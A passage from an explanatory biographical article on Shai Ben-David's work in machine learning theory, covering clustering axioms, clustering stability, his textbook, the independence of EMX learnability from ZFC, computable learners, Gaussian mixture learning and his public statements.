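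The bound is still correct here because it covers every rule in the class, including the absurd one, but it does not favor simple rules. Aaronson and colleagues add a preference for simplicity by considering rules that depend on only a few features. Their guarantee requires the domains to match only on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call the 2010 paper pioneering because it measured the difference between domains relative to a hypothesis class. They too find such bounds overly pessimistic, and instead average the error over the problems a learner might face. Their best possible learner requires the probability of each problem, which is a lot to assume in practice.

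### Can clustering have axioms?

Clustering means sorting unlabeled data into groups. Without labels there is no correct answer to compare the result with, and different methods often produce different groups. In *Attempts to Axiomatize Clustering*, his slides for a December workshop, Ben-David (2005) called for a research community with a common language and concrete open problems. He taught courses on the theoretical foundations of clustering at Waterloo in 2006 and 2008.

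The best-known result at the time was negative. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between points and return a grouping. He proposed three properties that such a function should have:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same positive number, as in changing miles to kilometers, leaves the groups unchanged.
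- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if points within a group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart.

No function has all three properties. Richness would require such a function to put every point in its own group for some distances A, and all points in one group for some distances B. If we multiply B by a large enough number, every distance becomes greater than the corresponding one in A. By scale invariance, there is still one group. But the new distances also result from A by moving points in different groups further apart, so by consistency every point should still be its own group.

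In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Ben-David and his doctoral student Margareta Ackerman disagreed with the many readers who had concluded that a general theory of clustering was impossible. They traced the problem to Kleinberg's consistency axiom. Suppose the data form six clear groups, and we move the groups apart until they form three distant pairs. The six groups are as good as before, but a division into three now looks better. The axiom still requires the clustering function to return six.

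They therefore applied the axioms to quality measures, which score a grouping. In their version of consistency, Kleinberg's change must not worsen the original grouping's score, but another grouping's score may improve more. One measure that satisfies all three revised axioms uses a center for each group. For every other point, it divides the distance to the nearest center by the distance to the second nearest, then averages these ratios, and a lower average is better. A point at distance 1 from its own center and 10 from the next has a ratio of 0.1, which doesn't change if all distances double. Moving the point closer to its own center, or further from the other, can only lower the ratio. Any nontrivial grouping gets the best score if all distances within its groups are 1 and all others are 10.

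Kleinberg's theorem remains true. A program that returns the grouping with the best score will violate his form of consistency, as the example with six groups shows. Ackerman and Ben-David refuted only the conclusion that reasonable principles for clustering must contradict one another. *Clustering Redemption* makes a similar case against the consistency axiom. A change in distances that the axiom covers can split one group into two clear subgroups, but the function must still treat them as one group.

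The revised axioms don't determine which measure to use, and the authors accepted that they had no independent definition of clustering to check the axioms against. They also added a fourth axiom, which rules out scores that depend on the identity of particular points. According to the University of Waterloo, the paper began a long line of work that classifies clustering methods by how their output changes with their input, so that users can choose one that suits their task.

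### When a stable answer is the wrong one

Many clustering methods require the user to choose the number of groups, k. A popular way to choose k is to test stability. The user clusters several random samples with the same k and prefers values of k for which the results hardly vary. If k is too large, the method has to split a real group, and if k is too small, it has to merge two. Which groups it splits or merges should then depend on the sample.

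Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), showed that this reasoning fails for large samples. They studied methods that choose a grouping by minimizing an objective function. For example, k-means places k centers to minimize the average squared distance from a point to its nearest center. If a single grouping minimizes the objective on the whole distribution, large samples lead to nearly that grouping every time, so the method is stable whether or not k is sensible. They proved that the method is unstable when a symmetry of the data produces several equally good groupings.

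Their example has data spread evenly over two blocks of the number line, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, so the natural choice is k = 2. With k = 3, k-means has to split one of the blocks, and splitting either one gives the same value of the k-means objective. The centers are at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14, depending on the sample, so the test correctly rejects k = 3.

Now suppose the left block holds 49% of the data and the right block 51%. Splitting the right block gives a k-means objective of about 0.823, and splitting the left gives about 0.843. Because k-means minimizes this objective, with enough data it will almost always split the right block, so k = 3 passes the test as well as k = 2 does. A user can therefore end up with three groups where there are two. The test does even worse on data spread evenly over a single interval, where every k is stable.

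The theorem applies to very large samples. In a sample of 100 points, the left block will hold more than half of them nearly 40% of the time, so k = 3 may still look unstable. The test can therefore become less informative as the sample grows. The theorem also assumes that the program finds the optimal solution, but real k-means programs often stop at a worse one, which can also cause instability.

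Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) then found that a clustering method is stable if little of the data lies near the boundaries of the best grouping, but that a stable method may still put boundaries through dense regions. They also found that, without strong assumptions about the distribution, nobody can guarantee how close the stability measured on a finite sample is to its true value.

### The textbook and the lectures

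Ben-David wrote *Understanding Machine Learning: From Theory to Algorithms* (2014) with Shai Shalev-Shwartz of the Hebrew University. The two had already written a 2011 paper with Amit Daniely and Sivan Sabato about learning with many possible labels. They showed that, in this setting, methods that choose a rule with the fewest errors on the sample can need substantially different numbers of examples. For yes-or-no rules, all such methods need roughly the same number.

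For example, suppose each rule has its own set of points, and labels those points with the set's name and all other points "none". A single example labeled with a set's name identifies the rule. If a learner has seen only the label "none", it can safely choose the rule that always answers "none". But the rule whose set contains every unseen point fits the sample equally well, and could be wrong on almost every new point.

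The textbook is for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students. It starts with PAC learning and the VC dimension, then derives the main practical methods, including linear prediction, boosting, support vector machines, decision trees and neural networks, and explains what theory can guarantee about them. Later chapters cover online learning, clustering (including Kleinberg's theorem) and more advanced ways of bounding error. Because the book came out in 2014, it has little on the large neural networks that now dominate the field. The standard bounds do not explain the success of these networks well.

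The University of Waterloo calls the book a standard course text around the world and had counted nearly 9,500 citations of it by 2025. By then, Ben-David's recorded lectures on machine learning and logic had more than 400,000 views on YouTube. He taught both subjects at Waterloo, where his doctoral students included Hassan Ashtiani. The two later worked together on learning mixtures of distributions.

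### Conferences and the association

Ben-David began holding offices in the learning-theory community while he was still at the Technion. He chaired the program committees, which select the papers, for three learning-theory conferences: EuroCOLT in 1997, COLT in 1999 and ALT in 2004.

In 2009 he became president of the Association for Computational Learning, which runs the COLT conference. The University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute say he served until 2012, though another biography gives 2011. Anyone who registers for COLT becomes a member of the association until the next conference. The members elect six directors for three-year terms, and the directors choose the president and the conference's locations, organizers and program chairs.

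Ben-David has since regularly overseen part of the review process as a senior area chair for COLT, ALT and the larger machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AISTATS.

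## Limits of learnability, public statements and present position, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Ben-David combined his two fields, set theory and machine learning, in *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC*, written with Pavel Hrubeš, Shay Moran, Amir Shpilka and Amir Yehudayoff. The paper described a learning problem that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle. A shorter version, "Learnability can be undecidable", appeared in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019.

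### Estimating the maximum

The problem is called EMX, for "estimating the maximum". In the paper's example, a website owner has a pool of ads, each aimed at certain people, and wants the ad whose audience visits the site most often, but has seen only a random sample of visitors. In general, the learner gets a family of sets and a random sample of points from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must choose a set in the family whose probability is within ε of the highest possible. As in PAC learning, the same sample size has to work for every distribution.

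The independence result is about the family of all finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. In the 2019 version, the data can come from any distribution concentrated on finitely many points, so some set in the family always has probability 1. A learner that returned only its sample could miss most of the probability, since a thousand draws from a uniform distribution over a million points cover at most 0.1% of it. The learner therefore has to include points outside the sample, but only finitely many.

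This is easy if the points come from a countable set, such as the fractions between 0 and 1, because they can be arranged in a list. The learner draws three points and returns every point on the list up to the latest of the three. It misses a third or more of the probability only if all three draws fall in an initial part of the list that holds at most two thirds of the probability. This happens with a chance of at most (2/3)³, or about 30%, whatever the source. With enough draws, the learner can reach any desired accuracy and confidence.

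The real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot all be put in a list. To find out what could be used instead of a list, Ben-David and his coauthors restated learning as a kind of data compression.

### Compression and the size of the continuum

A monotone compression scheme keeps only some of the points in a sample. A fixed reconstruction rule must then use only those points to return a finite set that contains the whole sample. If the points come from a countable set listed in a fixed order, one can compress two points to one by keeping the later of the two and returning every point up to it.

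Ben-David and colleagues proved that the finite subsets of a domain are EMX learnable exactly when, for some m, a scheme can compress m + 1 points to m. Applying the scheme repeatedly compresses a sample of any size to m points. The learner returns every point that can be reconstructed from some m points of its sample. If one of n + 1 sampled points is set aside at random, the learner can reconstruct it from the other n unless it is one of the m points to which all n + 1 compress. The learner therefore misses a new point with probability at most m/(n + 1).

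Conversely, suppose a learner needs d draws to capture more than two thirds of the probability most of the time, and the source is uniform on more than 3d/2 points. If the learner could never recover a point from the others, its output would contain at most the d points it had seen, less than two thirds of the total. So it must be able to recover at least one point, and a compression scheme can drop that point.

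Whether a scheme exists depends only on the size of the domain. Suppose the size is ℵ1, the next infinite size after that of the whole numbers. The axiom of choice lets us order the domain so that each point has only countably many points before it, and choose a list of those earlier points for each one. Given three points, we keep the last in the ordering, x. The other two are both on x's list, and we keep whichever comes later on that list. The reconstruction rule is to take x's list up to the other kept point.

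No scheme can compress two points to one on such a domain. Suppose one could, and let Y be a countably infinite subset of the domain. Together, the sets reconstructed from single points of Y contain only countably many points, so some point x is in none of them. The scheme must then compress the pair x, y to x for every y in Y. The set reconstructed from x would have to contain all of Y, which is impossible because that set is finite.

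The same reasoning applies to each successive infinite size, and each step up requires keeping one more point. The size of the interval from 0 to 1, called the continuum, therefore determines the answer.

| Size of the continuum | Continuum hypothesis | Best compression by one point | Finite subsets learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℵ1 | true | 3 points to 2 | yes |
| ℵ2 | false | 4 points to 3 | yes |
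| ℵk, for a finite k above 2 | false | k + 2 points to k + 1 | yes |
| above ℵω | false | none | no |

ZFC allows all of these sizes, so it can neither prove nor refute that the class is learnable. If the continuum hypothesis is false, the class may still be learnable. It is unlearnable only if the continuum is larger than ℵω, the size at the center of Ben-David's 1986 papers. Reyzin wrote in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, a commentary in *Nature*, that the finite subsets are learnable if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. That claim is too strong, because the hypothesis is equivalent to the existence of a scheme from three points to two.

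The paper also shows that no dimension of finite character can characterize EMX learnability. A dimension has finite character if, whenever it is at least d, finitely many points and sets are enough to show this. The VC dimension is an example. Set theorists can build two universes with the same real numbers and the same finite sets of them, where the continuum is ℵ1 in one and above ℵω in the other. Any dimension of finite character takes the same value in both, but the class of these finite sets is learnable only in the first.

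### Hart's objection

The schemes for uncountable domains rely on orderings and lists that nobody can write down. In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, the set theorist K. P. Hart (2019) required the functions to be reasonably explicit, specifically Borel measurable, which means they can be built from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits. He proved that no Borel measurable compression scheme exists for the interval, however large the continuum is.

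In the simplest case, the scheme keeps one of two distinct numbers, and its choice is continuous. Any such pair can move continuously to any other without the two numbers meeting, and the choice cannot switch between the larger and the smaller along the way. The scheme must therefore always keep the larger number or always keep the smaller. If it keeps the larger, the finite set it recovers from 0.8 would have to contain every smaller number, which is impossible because there are infinitely many. A Borel function is continuous on a large enough part of the space for a similar argument to work.

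It follows that no Borel measurable learner exists either, and Hart suggested changing the paper's title to "EMX-learning is impossible". He also pointed out that part of the set theory goes back to a 1951 theorem of Kazimierz Kuratowski, and that the problem does not require the interval. The simple scheme that reduces two points to one works if fractions replace the real numbers.

I think Hart's point settles how much the result matters in practice, although it leaves the theorem intact.

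A computer stores everything as a finite string of symbols, and there are only countably many such strings, so the finite subsets of any domain a computer can represent are learnable. The 2019 paper attributed the problem to its definition of learnability, which requires a learning function rather than an algorithm.

Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, also objected on philosophical grounds that the argument about dimensions treats set-theoretic universes in which the continuum has different sizes as equally legitimate. Someone who believes that the continuum has one true size would answer that the class either is or is not learnable, and that ZFC is too weak to settle which.

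### Learners that are programs

The obvious remedy was to require the learner to be an algorithm. *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (2020), by Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues, introduced computable PAC learning, in which both the learner and the rules it produces must be computer programs, with no limit on running time. The team found that a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability if the learner has to choose a rule from the class.

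Their counterexample uses numbered lists of proofs and formulas of arithmetic. Whenever proof i proves formula j, the class has a rule that answers yes on exactly two numbers, 2i and 2j + 1. The class has VC dimension at most 2. Suppose a program could learn the class and received a sample containing only copies of 2j + 1 labeled yes. A rule in the class fits this sample exactly when formula j has a proof, and the program must then return such a rule. Checking the returned rule would therefore show whether formula j is provable, but no program can decide this for every formula.

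The difficulty disappears if the learner may return rules from outside the class, because it can then use all rules that output yes on exactly two numbers. In *Open Problem*, Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021) asked whether, even with this freedom, there is a computable class of finite VC dimension that no program can learn.

Sterkenburg proved the next year that a candidate the team had proposed is such a class. For each number s, it has a rule that labels a program yes if the program halts within s steps when run on its own code. A larger s only adds to the programs labeled yes, so the VC dimension is 1, as for thresholds. But a computable learner for this class would yield a method that takes any n programs, for some large enough n, and finds a labeling of them that no rule in the class produces. One could then write n programs that each run this method on all n of them and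 halt exactly when it labels that program yes. For a large enough s, the rule would produce the labeling the method found, which is a contradiction.

In *Find a witness or shatter* (2023), Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved when a program can learn a class if it may output rules from outside that class. It can do so exactly when, for some k, another program can take any k + 1 points and find a labeling that no rule in the class produces. An ordinary VC dimension of k guarantees only that such a labeling exists. The paper also confirmed a conjecture of Ben-David and his coauthors that every class learnable in this sense is contained in a larger class that a program can learn using only rules from that larger class.

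These counterexamples depend on arbitrary choices, such as how formulas are numbered. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024), in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, proved that a program can learn any PAC learnable class whose rules a program can list, provided the class is "natural" in a technical sense that excludes such choices. A program can therefore probably learn the PAC learnable classes that people use in practice, at least when computing time doesn't matter.

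Even when programs are required, some learnability questions remain independent of ZFC. Sterkenburg showed that, if ZFC proves no false statements about whole numbers, there are infinitely many computable classes whose learnability it cannot settle. Matthias Caro had already constructed a class that is PAC learnable exactly when ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. These questions are about whole numbers, however, and do not depend on the size of the continuum.

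### Independence for a class of VC dimension two

Set theorists and learning theorists have since found independence in other settings, including some bandit problems, in which a learner's own choices determine what it observes. In November 2026, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra added another in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*. The paper considers a learner that sees only examples labeled yes, much as medical records list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely show that someone doesn't have it. The learner must choose a rule from the class, and the rule's errors on both yes and no examples count.

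Their class has a very large set A and a separate list of points called markers. Some rules answer yes on all of A and on one marker, and the others answer yes on a single point. If the sample contains several yes examples from A and no marker, the true rule must be of the first kind, but the learner can't tell which marker belongs to it. If it picks the wrong marker, and that marker often turns up as a no example, it will make many mistakes.

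A randomized learner picks a marker at random from a long list, so it is unlikely to pick a common one. A deterministic learner has to get this variety from the sample. If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can treat the points of A as numbers, find a fraction that splits the sample into two sizable groups, and use the number of sample points below that fraction to help choose the marker. This number varies unpredictably from sample to sample, so no marker comes up too often.

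This becomes impossible if A is large enough. By a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado, A then has an infinite subset on which the learner responds in the same way to every sample of a given size that has no repeated points. The learner either always picks the same marker or always returns a single point. An adversary who draws the examples from that subset can make either response fail.

In the paper's example, A has size ℵω. Under the generalized continuum hypothesis, this is large enough that no deterministic learner exists. Forcing can then add more than ℵω real numbers without adding any points or rules to the class, and in the new universe a learner does exist. In EMX, by contrast, extra real numbers make learning impossible because they enlarge the domain itself.

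The result is more striking than the one for EMX because the class has a VC dimension of two, but it is also narrower. ZFC proves that a randomized learner succeeds on this class. For every domain smaller than ℵω, which includes anything a computer can store, Ben-David and colleagues also gave three conditions that decide in ZFC whether a deterministic learner exists.

### Learning a distribution

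Compression also led to a result much closer to statistical practice. In *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017), Ashtiani, Harvey, Ben-David and three co-authors studied how many samples are needed to learn a mixture of Gaussians, a standard model for data with several overlapping groups. An earlier version won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2018.

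Each sample comes from one of k bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions in d dimensions, and the learner doesn't know which. The learner has to find a distribution that gives nearly the same probability to every set as the whole mixture does. About kd²/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient for an error of ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The d² is plausible because describing one Gaussian takes d averages and roughly d²/2 numbers for how the coordinates vary together. The best earlier guarantees grew like kd²/ε⁴ or k⁴d⁴/ε². Halving the error now takes about four times as many samples, rather than sixteen times as many under the first of these earlier guarantees.

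The method describes a distribution by a few well-chosen sample points and some extra bits. A single Gaussian has a short description of this form, and a mixture can be described by combining the descriptions of its parts. The learner tries every short description, which gives a finite list of candidates, and uses fresh samples to choose among them. This works even when the parts overlap almost completely, since the learner doesn't have to identify them. It also works when the data only roughly follow a mixture. But the running time is exponential in both k and d², so although the theorem establishes how much data is needed, the method isn't practical to run.

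In *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (2023), Lechner and Ben-David proved that no dimension determines which classes of distributions can be learned in the way the VC dimension does for classes of yes-or-no rules. Researchers had long hoped to find one. The paper appeared at COLT in 2024. Unlike the EMX result, its main result is a theorem of ZFC.

Lechner and Ben-David proved that, for any function one chooses, some learnable class of distributions needs a sample size that grows at least as fast as that function as ε shrinks. It follows that no dimension can give every learnable class a whole number that, together with ε and δ, determines a sufficient sample size. If one did, then with δ fixed, each value of the dimension would correspond to one function bounding the sample size as ε shrinks, so there would be only countably many of these functions. For any countable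 list of functions, we can construct one that eventually outgrows them all by making its value at step n larger than the values of the first n functions at that step. Some learnable class needs a sample size that grows at least as fast as this new function, and so eventually exceeds every bound on the list.

Lechner and Ben-David showed that no dimension of the usual form can separate learnable classes from unlearnable ones, even if it doesn't have to give sample sizes. In the usual form, a class is unlearnable exactly when it passes every test on a countable list, and finitely many members are enough to pass each test. They built a learnable class that passes every test by combining finite pieces of unlearnable classes, one for each test, with later pieces ever closer to a single learnable class. Only finitely many pieces matter at any given accuracy, so the whole class is learnable. Characterizations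 of some other form remain possible, and individual families such as Gaussian mixtures can still have exact answers.

Ben-David, Lechner and two coauthors also proved in 2021 that no useful representation of personal data can guarantee fairness across different tasks. Some researchers had hoped to process such data once, into a "fair representation", so that any classifier trained on it would treat groups equally. Suppose a representation sorts loan applicants into two categories, and the same share of men as of women falls into each. A lender who accepts only one category then accepts men and women at equal rates. In another town the shares may differ, and the same rule would then accept men and women at different rates.

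### Public statements

Ben-David commented on the EMX result in a 2019 University of Waterloo press release, *Measuring AI's ability to learn is difficult*. He said that many tools are very successful but nobody understands why, and "nobody can provide guarantees that they will continue to be successful". He said we know exactly what machine learning can do for yes-or-no questions, but in more general settings we cannot tell learnable tasks from unlearnable ones.

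The remark about guarantees is a reasonable view of the field, but it doesn't follow from the EMX theorem, which is not about existing tools. Ben-David's work on domain adaptation supports it better, because the guarantees there depend on a joint error that the learner usually cannot check. The remark about yes-or-no questions holds if learners are treated as mathematical functions, but his paper of the following year showed that the VC dimension does not fully determine what is learnable when the learner must be a program.

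The University of Waterloo wrote that no mathematical method could ever determine whether an AI-based tool can handle a given task in the EMX model. The theorem concerns only one family of sets over an uncountable domain. A real website has finitely many possible visitors, and every family of sets over a finite domain is learnable from enough data. Reyzin was more careful and acknowledged that the result might have no practical importance.

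### Present position

Ben-David is still a professor at Waterloo and a member of the Vector Institute, and the November 2026 paper lists both affiliations. He became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a position funded through a national research program, in 2018 or 2019, depending on the source. Waterloo made him a University Research Chair in 2020 for a term of up to seven years. The Association for Computing Machinery included him in its 2023 class of Fellows, and the Royal Society of Canada elected him a Fellow in 2025.
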